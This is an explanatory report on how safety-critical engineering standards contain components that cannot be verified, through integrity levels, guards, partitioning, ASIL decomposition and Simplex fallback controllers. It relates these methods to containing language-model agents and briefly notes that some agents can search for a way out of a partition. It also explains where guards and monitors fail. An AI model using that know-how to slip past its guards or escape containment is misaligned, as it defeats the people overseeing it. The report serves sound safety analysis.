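# How safety-critical standards handle components that cannot be verified, and what transfers to language-model agents

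## Why testing cannot show that a critical component is safe enough

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, such as an airliner's flight controls, a car's brakes or a nuclear reactor's shutdown system. The industries that build these systems follow written standards, and much of the work under those standards is showing that each critical part behaves correctly. An unverifiable component is a part for which nobody can show this, by analysis or feasible testing, to the level its role demands. Engineers have still put such parts into service for decades, by designing the rest of the system so that a fault in the part can do only limited harm.

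Machine learning has made this special case common. The newest example is the language-model agent, a language model (a neural network trained to produce text) that works on a task by repeatedly choosing actions, such as running a program or sending an email, and reading the results. Whether the older arrangements can also contain an agent depends a good deal on why verification fails, which takes some vocabulary and fairly simple arithmetic to explain.

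### The vocabulary, with a lift as the example

A hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm, such as a lift car moving with its doors open. A failure is a departure from what the system should do, such as the controller starting the motor while the doors are open. A fault is the cause of a failure, in this case perhaps a programming mistake that makes the controller briefly ignore the door sensor after a power cut.

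Verification means showing that an implementation meets its specification, while validation means checking that the specification is the right one. Suppose the specification for an elevator controller is "no power to the motor unless the door contact is closed". Engineers verify the controller by showing that it obeys this rule in every case. But a worn brake can let the car drift with the motor off, so a controller that obeys the rule perfectly could still let a passenger fall. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that engineers can in principle verify with perfect accuracy. Validation cannot be as certain because it rests on assumptions about the world.

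A part's integrity level is how much rigour a standard demands of it, based on the harm its failure can cause. A lift's door circuit needs a high level, while its floor display hardly needs one. Aviation uses development assurance levels (DAL, with A the strictest), car makers use automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL, with D the strictest), and industrial plants use safety integrity levels (SIL, with 4 the strictest).

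A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For the lift, the top claim might be that passengers will not fall into the shaft. The engineers would break that claim into smaller ones about the doors, the brake and the controller, and support each with tests, calculations or inspections. UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles, is built around such an argument.

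### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators sort failure conditions by severity and set a ceiling on how often each kind may occur. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses these:

| Class | Typical effect | Allowed average rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
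| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less |

The last figure, 10⁻⁹ per hour, goes back to Concorde. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left one per ten million hours for all the systems together. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ each. The figure is therefore an allocation based partly on guesses. The FAA adopted it in 1982 and has kept it because aircraft designed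 this way have had an acceptable record in service. It has always applied alongside a requirement that, as a rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure.

The target is rough but not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, cite an estimate that if a system just meets the target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Bloomfield and Rushby think it plausible that self-driving cars will have to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, given how the public reacts to deaths caused by machines. That would make the target for cars as strict as the one for aviation, or stricter.

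### What failure-free hours are worth

The obvious way to show that a component meets such a target is to run it and count the failures. Software does not wear out, so any fault is there from the start, and the program fails when it receives an input that it handles wrongly. Because inputs arrive unpredictably, engineers can treat these failures as random events with an average rate of λ per hour. The chance of running for t hours without a failure is then e^(−λt).

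Suppose the true rate sits exactly at the limit, 10⁻⁹. To claim with 95% confidence that a component is better than that, testers want a run so long that a component at the limit would survive it only 5% of the time:

e^(−t/10⁹) = 0.05, so t = 10⁹ × ln 20 ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours.

Three billion hours of testing would take about 340,000 years with one copy of the program running day and night, or 340 years with a thousand copies. One failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. If the developers then fix the fault, the result is strictly a new program, and the count of hours starts again.

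If a component has run for n hours without failure and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini calculate that its chance of running for a further t hours without failure is n/(n + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half, and the chance of reaching a billion hours is about one in a million. To be 99% sure of even the next 1,000 hours, a tester needs to have seen 99,000 hours without failure.

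In 1993, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion using classical statistics in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated the expected testing time to produce one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a requirement ten times stricter than the figure above. The expected time was more than a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

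Repairing faults as testing finds them doesn't make the testing time practical. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the improvement in failure rates as faults were removed, using data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program the failure rate fell steeply as testers removed the first six faults, and the fitted trend would reach the target rate after 23 were removed. Finding the 23rd fault alone would take some 340,000 years. Across all six programs, the wait for the last necessary fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The waits are so long because testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini mention data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

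Testing can be enough for a system that rarely receives input and can be tested quickly. Butler and Finelli note that if a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, reaching the same target takes only about 16 months. A flight controller reads its sensors ten times a second or more, so testing it at that speed would be no faster than running it in normal operation.

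All of these figures are optimistic because they assume ideal tests. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, ideal tests require testers to draw inputs at random from the conditions of real use, know the right answer to each, and have reason to think the future will resemble the past. A software update or a slow build-up of stored data can make that last assumption false.

### What the standards add to testing

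The FAA accepts that nobody can exhaustively test a complex system, because nobody can list all its states. It lets manufacturers rely on development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. This work must be more rigorous where a failure would do more harm. For aircraft software, the accepted guidance is DO-178C.

Engineers trace every requirement to the code that implements it and every piece of code back to a requirement. Reviewers examine the requirements, the design and the code. Testers derive their tests from the requirements, then measure coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercised. If the tests didn't reach some of the code, a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there. At the strictest level, the tests must also show that each condition in each decision can change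 the outcome by itself.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish three purposes of such work. *Intent* means that the specification captures the requirements, and *correctness* means that the code does what the specification describes. *Innocuity* means that anything else included, such as unused functions in a software library, does no harm. In their account, the work produces justified confidence that few or no faults remain.

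The 1985 aviation software guidance, quoted by Littlewood and Strigini, left out numerical requirements because its drafters found no way to estimate the probability of remaining software errors that they could trust to the necessary level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the committee behind IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial control equipment, highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, the highest safety level, while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that, since nobody can prove the required failure rate, regulators certify on other and, strictly, insufficient grounds. The safety record of airliners suggests that those grounds are better than they sound, but that record comes from conventional software that people designed and could read.

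### Why a trained network defeats these methods

A neural network is a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. Developers arrive at its behaviour by experiment rather than by writing it down, and Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the result is too opaque to be understood in the detail that assurance needs.

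A requirement such as "detect pedestrians" is hard to trace into a neural network because it has no complete written definition, only training examples, and no weight or group of weights corresponds to it as a line of code would. Reviewers can check the short program that runs the network, but the network's behavior depends mainly on thousands or billions of numbers, where there is little for them to read. Code coverage is worthless as evidence because the program multiplies and adds in much the same order whatever the input, so a single photograph can exercise nearly every line. Innocuity is also hard to show, because the network may have learned any number of unwanted regularities from its examples, and there is no unused function to find and delete.

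This judgement applies to present methods. Bloomfield and Rushby consider proposals for AI with mathematical guarantees speculative, and they see some merit in a rival approach that seeks confidence through careful training, testing and internal safeguards. But they object that better average behaviour doesn't amount to a justified bound on the failure rate, which the standards require.

### How confidence in the design multiplies a test

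Tracing and review yield no failure rate, but they change how much an engineer can conclude from a test. The formula n/(n + t) applies to an observer who knows nothing about the component except its test record. An engineer who also has good reason to believe that the component has no faults at all can conclude much more from the same hours of testing.

Conservative Bayesian inference is a way of calculating how much more. Let p be the probability, judged before testing, that the component is free of faults. If it does have faults, it fails at some unknown rate λ. After n failure-free hours, the chance of t more is

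(p + (1 − p) e^(−λ(n+t))) / (p + (1 − p) e^(−λn)).

Nobody knows λ, so the method uses whichever value gives the worst answer, which is why it is called "conservative". With p = 0.95 and t = 10n, the answer never drops below about 0.96. The observer without prior knowledge should expect the same tenfold extrapolation to succeed one time in eleven. Most of the 0.96 comes from the engineers' prior confidence of 0.95, but the test also makes it unlikely that the component has a fault that would show up soon.

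Bloomfield and Rushby combine the tenfold rule with bootstrapping. A new aircraft type doesn't need a billion safe hours in its first year, because only a few aircraft are flying. It might need 100,000, which by the tenfold rule takes 10,000 hours of testing, a little over a year on one copy. A first year of operation without failures then counts as evidence for the second year, when the fleet is larger, and so on. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, objects to bootstrapping from tests and accumulated mileage alone, but accepts it where there is already justified confidence in the system. He also notes that early passengers bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but say the early risk is still within tolerable limits.

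The guaranteed chance of a tenfold extrapolation depends heavily on p. It falls from 0.96 to about 0.6 when p is lowered to 0.5, and to about 0.09 when p is 0.05, which is no better than ignorance. A high p is hard to justify even for ordinary software. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a developer's ten successes in ten earlier projects support only an 11-in-12 expectation that the next will succeed, and in 1993 they doubted that combining such evidence with tests would improve matters dramatically. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) study the probability that software is perfect, meaning that it will never fail in a given operating environment, but only for systems simple enough to be "possibly perfect". *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) shows how an expert's high confidence in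 a strong claim can support a weaker claim that others can safely use.

None of this helps with a trained network. Its developers cannot argue for a high p from a design they don't understand, and they usually know that p is zero because the network has already made mistakes on its test set. The formula also starts from n hours without failure, which such a network doesn't achieve. Bootstrapping is weaker too, because it relies on the component staying the same. Littlewood and Strigini warn that repairing conventional software can introduce a new fault of any severity, and that only a long run without failures afterwards can restore confidence. Retraining a network is also a repair, and it may change every weight at once.

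### Software of uncertain pedigree

The problem of opaque components predates neural networks. Builders of critical systems have long wanted to buy ready-made operating systems, libraries and other programs from suppliers who had not followed any safety standard and might not provide the source code. Such programs are called commercial off-the-shelf software (COTS) or software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP), and Bloomfield and Rushby regard the methods developed for them as closely related to those they now recommend for AI.

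One of those methods is to argue from operating history. A client may ask an assessor to accept an operating system for a SIL 3 function because it has run for many hours in the field without trouble. The same arithmetic applies, but the target is easier to reach. SIL 3 in continuous use allows at most one dangerous failure per ten million hours, so 95% confidence takes about 30 million failure-free hours, which 3,400 machines can accumulate in a year. The argument holds only if the machines ran the same version in the same way and somebody would have noticed the failures. Littlewood and Strigini add that the reliability of one program can differ greatly from one site to another, and that no known method converts a record from one environment into a prediction for another.

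The other method is to make safety depend as little as possible on the component. Designers keep the safety functions small and separate, use the computer's hardware to stop purchased software from overwriting the memory those functions use, and make any safety monitor as independent of the main control system as they can. Standards then allow a lower integrity level for the parts outside the critical core. Under British nuclear guidance, as Littlewood and Strigini report it, an assessor could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence. A plant that needed greater reliability had to get it from a separate protection system.

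## Separating components and assigning them different integrity levels

The British nuclear rule limits the reliability that can be claimed for one program and requires a separate protection system to provide the rest. Aviation, car making and general industry have similar rules, which let engineers build a part to a lower integrity level if a separate part, assured to the full level, catches its dangerous failures.

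A lift shows why it is reasonable to give separate components different integrity levels. Suppose a building owner installs a controller that uses a trained network to predict where passengers will call from next. Nobody can verify the controller, but a simple electrical interlock cuts power to the motor whenever a door contact is open, whatever the controller commands. The controller's likely remaining mistakes are to leave the car standing or send people to the wrong floor. These are inconvenient rather than dangerous, so the controller needs little rigour. The demanding integrity level applies to the interlock instead, which is simple enough to verify to that level.

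The argument does not hold if the interlock misses a failure that matters, or if the controller can disable or mislead it. Much of the detail in the standards is meant to prevent these two problems.

### How aviation assigns levels

Aircraft makers determine integrity levels using ARP4754, guidelines from the engineering body SAE International for developing aircraft and their systems. They list the aircraft's functions and consider what would happen if each one stopped, worked wrongly, or acted when it shouldn't. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* notes that malfunction and unintended function are often more serious than loss of the function. For example, an autopilot that disconnects with a warning leaves the pilots flying by hand, but one that quietly lowers the nose during an approach may kill everyone on board, so the autopilot's level is based on the second failure.

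A catastrophic failure condition requires level A, a hazardous one level B, a major one level C and a minor one level D. For software, DO-178C sets 71 objectives at level A, 62 at level C and 26 at level D.

In this report, a guard is any component that checks another and can block or replace its action. DO-178C covers guards in a clause on what it calls safety monitoring. If a guard directly monitors a function for failures that would contribute to a hazard, the developers may lower the function's software to the level that corresponds to *losing* the function. In the autopilot example, a guard that disconnects the autopilot whenever it commands a dangerous pitch turns a malfunction into a loss. If loss is only a major failure condition, the autopilot software drops from level A to level C.

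The clause sets three conditions on the guard:

- Its own software takes the level of the worst failure of the function it watches, so the autopilot's guard is level A.
- It must detect the faults it is there to detect under all necessary conditions. A guard that trips on sudden pitch commands but misses a slow drift into the ground has a hole in its fault coverage.
- The failure that causes the hazard must not also disable the guard. If the autopilot dives because its altitude reading is wrong, a guard that uses the same reading will see nothing amiss.

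The reduction helps only if losing the function is tolerable. On an airliner whose controls work entirely through computers, losing pitch control is itself catastrophic, so a guard that can only switch things off doesn't help. A backup has to take over, as the next section discusses.

ARP4754 also limits how far a component's level can be lowered. If a catastrophe requires errors in two independent parts, developers can build one to level A and the other to the level that matches the worst effect of its own errors, but no lower than C. They can also build both to B. For a hazardous failure condition, the options are one part at B and the other no lower than D, or both at C. Level C still requires traced requirements and tests that execute every statement, neither of which means much for a trained network. On a plain reading, then, adding even a perfect guard isn't enough by itself to permit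 a network in a function whose failure could be catastrophic.

### Splitting a requirement in a car

Car makers follow ISO 26262, which rates each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily the driver could control the outcome. The rating runs from ASIL A to ASIL D, or is QM ("quality management") where ordinary good practice is enough. Every part that helps perform a function inherits that function's level.

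The way to lower it is called ASIL decomposition. Engineers replace one safety requirement with two redundant ones, give them to independent parts, and choose from a short list of permitted pairs:

| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | D + QM, C + A, or B + B |
| C | C + QM, or B + A |
| B | B + QM, or A + A |
| A | A + QM |

Engineers write the original level in brackets, so QM(D) means a part built to ordinary quality standards within a function that started at D. The brackets keep the original level visible when a later split starts from the reduced level. No Magic, a maker of modelling software, lists B(D) + A(D) among the valid ways to divide a part that is already C(D).

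The D + QM row is more permissive than anything in ARP4754. It lets a car maker use a part that was not developed to any safety standard in the most critical class of function, as long as the part it is paired with meets ASIL D in full.

The sums in the table, which count A as one and D as four, are a convention and do not represent probabilities. Favaro and Piovesan (2011), in *Experience with ISO 26262 ASIL Decomposition*, describe decomposition as a qualitative idea that mainly addresses systematic faults, such as design mistakes. It does not relax the original level's targets for random hardware failures, such as a transistor burning out. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), written by participants in the development of ISO 26262, makes the same distinction and reports that companies had applied the method in ways not fully consistent with its intent.

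Each of the two parts must be able to achieve the safety goal by itself. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that if the parts are not sufficiently independent, both redundant requirements go back to the original level, and the designers lose the savings they hoped for. DFA is dependent failure analysis, the search for ways one event could defeat both parts.

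### Industrial plant

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, which puts more weight on numbers. IEC 61508 lets a plant's ordinary control system stay outside the safety rules if nobody claims that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours. A separate protection system then provides the safety.

Suppose a chemical reactor's control system lets the pressure run too high about once in 100,000 hours, or roughly every 11 years. A separate SIL 3 shutdown system fails, at worst, about once in 1,000 demands. If the two fail independently, an uncontrolled pressure rise happens about once in 100 million hours, or every 11,000 years, which is a thousandfold improvement. But if the same frozen pipe disables both systems' pressure sensors, the true figure could be close to once in 11 years.

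IEC 61508 also allows something closer to decomposition. Designers can combine two sufficiently independent elements, each adequate for SIL 2 with respect to design faults, and treat the pair as adequate for SIL 3. They can do this only once, so they cannot reach SIL 4 by combining SIL 1 elements.

### A parking brake from ASIL D to QM

Favaro and Piovesan use the example of a controller that reads several sensors and starts an electric motor. They don't specify what the motor does, so suppose it clamps a car's parking brake. Clamping the brake on a motorway could lock the rear wheels and spin the car, and the hazard analysis rates the function ASIL D. The safety goal is to avoid unwanted activation, and the safe state is "motor off".

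Every component initially inherits ASIL D, including the sensors, the processor and all its software, the motor's driver circuit, and the motor.

The engineers first lower some of these levels without any decomposition. The motor is brushless and three-phase, so it turns only when it receives precisely timed signals on three wires. A broken driver circuit couldn't produce those signals by accident, so neither it nor the motor can violate the safety goal alone, and both drop to QM. This argument would fail for a motor that runs on direct current.

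Next they return to the hazard analysis and see that clamping is dangerous only above a certain speed, perhaps 10 km/h. They add a speed sensor and a guard that forbids activation above that speed. An accident now requires both a wrong command and a failed guard. The integrity levels don't change, though, because the guard runs on the same processor, among the same D-rated software, so no components have been separated.

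Running the application at QM(D) and the guard at D(D) on one processor splits the software but not the hardware. Favaro and Piovesan consider this acceptable only if the two components are independent at every level, and they note that the components still share the operating system, the firmware, the memory and the arithmetic unit of the processor. Any shared part that could defeat the safety goal has to stay at D. Favaro and Piovesan conclude that splitting the software raises too many issues in this case, and that it is often harder and more expensive than splitting the hardware.

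The designers therefore move the guard to its own chip, a programmable gate array, which is in effect a fixed sequence of logic programmed once. It has its own clock and power supply, runs no operating system, and costs about a tenth as much as a full processor. When the speed exceeds the threshold, the chip disables the driver circuit. The chip is rated ASIL D(D), and the main processor, with its operating system and application, drops to QM(D).

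The table also allows B + B and C + A. B + B would mean two comparable processors running deliberately different software, which Favaro and Piovesan call prohibitively expensive. C + A could suit a project that has to reuse an old safety chip too simple to meet more than A, so the main processor would have to meet C.

Suppose the manufacturer later replaces the application with a trained network that decides, from the seat, door and pedal sensors, when the driver has parked. The chip doesn't change, and the safety argument still holds because the chip reads only the speed. The network can't clamp the brake at 100 km/h however it fails, so the argument doesn't depend on knowing its failure modes.

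The chip doesn't guard against the network's other mistakes, though. If the network releases the brake on a hill, the car rolls away at a speed below the threshold. Preventing that is a separate safety goal and needs its own guard, which must recognise a car parked on a slope. Service brakes are harder still to guard. Schrade's dissertation on purely electromechanical brakes finds that such a system must guarantee at least gentle braking at ASIL D. Losing motor power is the hazard in that case, so a chip that can only switch things off would make it worse.

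### Sharing a computer without sharing faults

Putting a component on its own chip separates it from the others with little extra work. Aircraft long took a similar approach, with one computer system for the autopilot, another for the autothrottle (which manages engine thrust), and so on. Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, calls this a federated architecture. Its main advantage is that a fault in one function can hardly spread to the others, because the functions share very little.

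Giving each function its own computer is wasteful, however, and a large airliner of that period could have as many as 50 processors among its major functions. Rushby argues that it also reduces safety. Thrust and pitch affect each other, but separate computers managed them and no higher function coordinated the two. He attributes some of the confusing autopilot modes behind fatal crashes to that artificial division. The alternative, integrated modular avionics, puts many functions on shared computers.

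If software with a low integrity level can disturb critical software on the same machine, its failures are as serious as the critical software's, so developers must assure everything to the highest level present. Partitioning removes that obligation by preventing one component's faults from affecting another's memory, processor time or devices. Without partitioning, a self-test routine or an advisory message in a level A function would need level A assurance, which discourages designers from adding features that might improve safety.

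Rushby's benchmark is that software in one partition should behave and perform the same whatever the software in the others does, except for the effects of messages that the functions are meant to exchange. If a system meets this benchmark, engineers can test and certify one function on the real computer with the other partitions empty, and expect the result to hold when other suppliers' programs are added.

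Car standards call the corresponding goal freedom from interference, meaning that no failure in one element cascades into another and so violates a safety requirement. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), Part 9 of ISO 26262, treats this "coexistence" of elements in a separate clause from decomposition, because decomposition also requires freedom from common causes of failure. Two programs that cannot affect each other can still fail together if one engineer misread the same requirement when writing both. A later section covers the evidence on how often separate teams make the same mistake.

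### One runaway loop in an unpartitioned computer

A flight computer might run pitch control (level A) every 50 milliseconds and, in between, a program that displays maintenance messages (level D). The message program copies text into a buffer, a reserved area of memory, until it reaches an end marker. If a message arrives without the marker, the program keeps copying and can write past the end of the buffer.

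A loop that writes text into a buffer can run past the buffer's end. If the next addresses hold the numbers that set how strongly the elevators respond, the loop replaces them with letters. The worst part is that the pitch program doesn't crash, so the next time it runs, it uses the corrupted settings. Rushby reports that the Phobos 1 spacecraft was lost this way, when a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight control function.

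On many processors, programs operate devices by writing to special addresses, so a stray write can act as a command. Rushby gives the loss of another spacecraft, Clementine, as an example of how garbage data can affect a device. A software fault sent the data over an unprotected bus (the shared wiring between components), and an attached device interpreted it as a command to fire all the thrusters without limit.

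Meanwhile, the loop never releases the processor, and the 50-millisecond mark passes without any pitch control. The usual last resort is a watchdog timer, which restarts the computer unless a program regularly resets the timer. Pitch control is unavailable during the restart, and if the faulty message is still waiting, the loop begins again. A watchdog can also fail to trigger, as it did when the Magellan probe got stuck in a loop that did nothing except reset the timer.

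### The same loop in a partitioned computer

Partitioning gives each program its own region of memory. A small, privileged program called the kernel controls the processor's memory management unit, a circuit that checks every memory address a program uses against a table of permitted ones. The runaway loop first damages the message program's own data, which is in the same partition. When it tries to write past the edge of that region, the circuit blocks the write, so the pitch settings stay intact. Control then passes to the kernel, which can stop the partition and restart it.

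Suppose instead that the loop never touches memory outside its own region. ARINC 653, the main avionics standard for partitioned operating systems, handles this with a fixed timetable. In the example, pitch control might have the first 20 milliseconds of every 50, the message program the next 10, and the cockpit displays the rest. The kernel sets a timer before each window. When the message program's time runs out, the timer interrupts the loop, and the kernel saves the processor's state and loads that of the display program. At the next 50-millisecond mark, pitch control runs as usual. The loop wastes the message program's 10 milliseconds in every cycle, so the crew loses only its maintenance messages.

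Devices are trickier because the loop could be holding one, such as a data recorder that pitch control also uses, when its time runs out. The kernel can take the recorder back by force, but that may not help much if the recorder is halfway through an operation. Rushby therefore concludes that partitions shouldn't share such devices directly. A separate management partition should own the device, accept requests from the others, and ensure that no client's actions affect the service others receive. Devices that write to memory themselves need to be restricted too, since on some machines their writes bypass the memory management unit. One remedy is to cut or hard-wire some of the device's address lines so that it can't physically reach another partition's memory.

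This shifts a great deal of trust to the kernel and its hardware. Rushby puts the criticality of the partitioning mechanism at or above that of the most critical function it supports, so in the example it is at least level A. That is a reason to keep the kernel small and put device management elsewhere. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools for avionics, quotes a warning against treating compliance with ARINC 653, the timetable standard, as assurance of robust partitioning. The standard defines the interfaces and services, but developers still have to show that their implementation isolates the partitions.

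Developers can also check memory accesses in software. With software fault isolation, a tool examines each program's machine code and adds a test before any memory access that it can't prove safe in advance. Rushby cites a reported slowdown of only 4%. However, someone has to analyse every program, whereas a hardware scheme needs certifying once.

With the software method, cosmic radiation can flip a bit in an address after the check, but Rushby shows that the added risk is small. Let p be the chance that radiation upsets any one function, and q the chance that an upset function then writes outside its partition and damages another. With n other functions on the machine, stray writes occur with probability npq, but only about one in n hits a given function. That function's total risk rises from p to p(1 + q), regardless of n. Rushby is more concerned about a memory management unit with millions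 of transistors, where one flipped bit could redirect all of a partition's accesses into another partition's memory.

### Several cores at once

The timetable assumes that only one program runs at a time, but a multicore processor runs programs on several cores at once. The cores share a memory connection and often a cache, a small, fast store of recently used data.

If pitch control runs on one core and the message program on another, the same loop in the message program can still delay pitch control. Neither program can access the other's memory, but the loop now writes to main memory as fast as the hardware allows, so pitch control has to wait every time it needs a value from there. A calculation that took 15 milliseconds in testing may take 25 and miss its deadline, even though both programs stay within their assigned addresses and time windows.

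Developers can reduce the effect by dividing up the cache, by limiting how much memory traffic each core may generate, or by leaving the other cores idle while the critical program runs, which loses much of the benefit of having them. According to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), DO-178C extended partitioning to software on different hardware platforms, which brings multicore processors into the analysis. Later guidance from the FAA and its European counterpart asks applicants to identify each path of this kind, called an interference channel, and to verify that their measures work. Applicants can't easily be sure they have found every channel, and so addressed it, because chip makers don't publish everything about how their hardware arbitrates between cores.

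### What crosses the boundary

Partitioning stops a program from changing anything it isn't authorized to change, but it doesn't check whether the values the program is allowed to send are correct. If a partition that estimates airspeed reports 250 knots while the aircraft is flying at 150, the kernel still delivers the number promptly and intact, and the receiving program acts on it.

According to the FAA's list of changes from the previous edition, reviewers applying DO-178C should confirm that a component at a higher software level can protect itself from erroneous inputs sent by a lower-level one. A range check can reject an airspeed of 2,500 knots, but to detect an incorrect reading of 250 knots, the receiving component needs another source of information, such as a second sensor or a calculation from engine power and pitch.

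Stale data is easier to handle. Rushby describes a proposal in which the sender attaches an expiry time to each value. If oil temperature can change by at most 1% of its range per second and the reading must be accurate to half a percent, the sender marks the reading as good for 500 milliseconds. The receiver can then tell when to stop using it without knowing anything about engines. But the receiver can't tell from the expiry time whether the sensor was wrong to begin with.

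When a learned component is wrong, its output is usually plausible, like a false airspeed reading of 250 knots, rather than obviously impossible, like one of 2,500. Whether a separate guard can recognise a plausible wrong answer depends on the task, and isolating the guard from the component does not ensure that it can.

### Faults are not attackers

The safety case for a partition assumes that whatever is inside it fails by accident. Rushby compares partitioning with computer security, and the two have much in common. DiVito (1998) used mathematics from security research to build a formal model of avionics partitioning for NASA, and demonstrated it on three candidate designs.

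Fault containment and security have different requirements for details that are unlikely to cause trouble by accident but that an attacker could exploit. When the kernel switches partitions, it can leave old values in some of the processor's registers, its small internal stores, without weakening fault containment, provided that the next program doesn't rely on them. This is unacceptable for security because the next program could read the previous program's data. Rushby also mentions processors that an ordinary program can freeze by issuing certain instructions with certain values. A faulty program might issue that combination once in the life of a fleet, but an attacker who has read the list of known bugs could do it deliberately.

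Safety-critical industries have separate standards for attacks, such as DO-326A for aircraft, ISO/SAE 21434 for cars and IEC 62443 for industrial control systems. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, added references to cybersecurity but leaves the subject to other documents. A partition may have an excellent safety argument but no argument that it can withstand an attack. This matters when the software inside can search for a way out, as some language-model agents can.

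### The level is only as good as the hazard analysis: MCAS

The rules described so far all depend on how a hazard is classified. If the classification is wrong, engineers can follow every later rule and still build too little protection. The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented recent case.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor on the fuselage reported too high an angle. Faulty readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

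Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee explained in its 2019 report on the Lion Air crash that Boeing had classified unintended MCAS movement in the normal flight envelope as "major". On the FAA's scale, that permits a failure about once in 100,000 flight hours. Boeing therefore didn't have to carry out the more rigorous analyses required for hazardous and catastrophic conditions, which trace how component failures lead to the outcome. The rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe didn't apply either, because Boeing hadn't classified the condition as catastrophic. MCAS took its angle-of-attack reading from one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

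The classification rested on Boeing's assumption that a crew would recognise the unwanted movement and counter it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the tail without simulating the sensor failure that would cause the movement. In the real flights, the bad sensor also produced a stall warning and disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings, so the crews faced several alarms at once. In 2020 the US House transportation committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a 2012 simulator session, and had found the result catastrophic.

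After the early assessments, Boeing also raised how far MCAS could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, so that it would work at low speed. The software could activate again a few seconds after the pilots had corrected it, but its classification stayed at major.

Bloomfield and Rushby list MCAS among system failures, which come largely from unanticipated interactions between parts that meet their requirements, sometimes triggered by a single component fault. MCAS fits this description because its software did what the specification called for. Building it to a higher integrity level would have produced a more careful implementation of the same behaviour. A correct classification would have forced a different architecture, because a function whose failure could be catastrophic can't depend on one sensor. The version that the FAA approved in November 2020 compares both sensors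 and stays off if they disagree. It also activates only once for each high-angle event and never moves the tail further than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the control column.

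## Switching to a verified backup controller

The guards described so far mostly prevent harm by switching something off, which can't protect an airliner that has to keep flying. In the Simplex architecture, an unverified controller runs the system until a decision module hands control to a simpler backup controller that engineers have shown can keep the system safe.

The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the idea in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the idea was originally meant to let engineers try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software while the system was running. Foo's slides on Sha's article, also titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, describe a public demonstration that Sha's group built at the University of Illinois. It used a real inverted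 pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. Anyone could submit a control program over the web, even one with deliberate bugs. When control deteriorated, the verified software took over and kept the rod upright.

### A fast sorting program that nobody trusts

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with the example of sorting a list. Sorting correctly is critical, while sorting quickly is only desirable. Suppose engineers can verify a slow program, bubble sort, but not a complicated fast one. They run the two programs in separate partitions. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the fast program takes too long or returns the items out of order, bubble sort sorts them instead.

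For a million items, bubble sort can need about 500 billion comparisons, but checking a finished list takes only about a million. The combined system always sorts correctly, whatever the fast program does. Sha points out that this would still be true if a person did the sorting.

A flight controller is harder to check because no quick test can establish that a steering command is correct. Many commands are acceptable, and the best one depends on what happens later. In Sha's solution, the decision module checks only whether the proposed command would leave the aircraft in a state from which the fallback could keep it safe. It rejects any command that might take the aircraft out of those states and accepts all others, including clumsy or wasteful ones.

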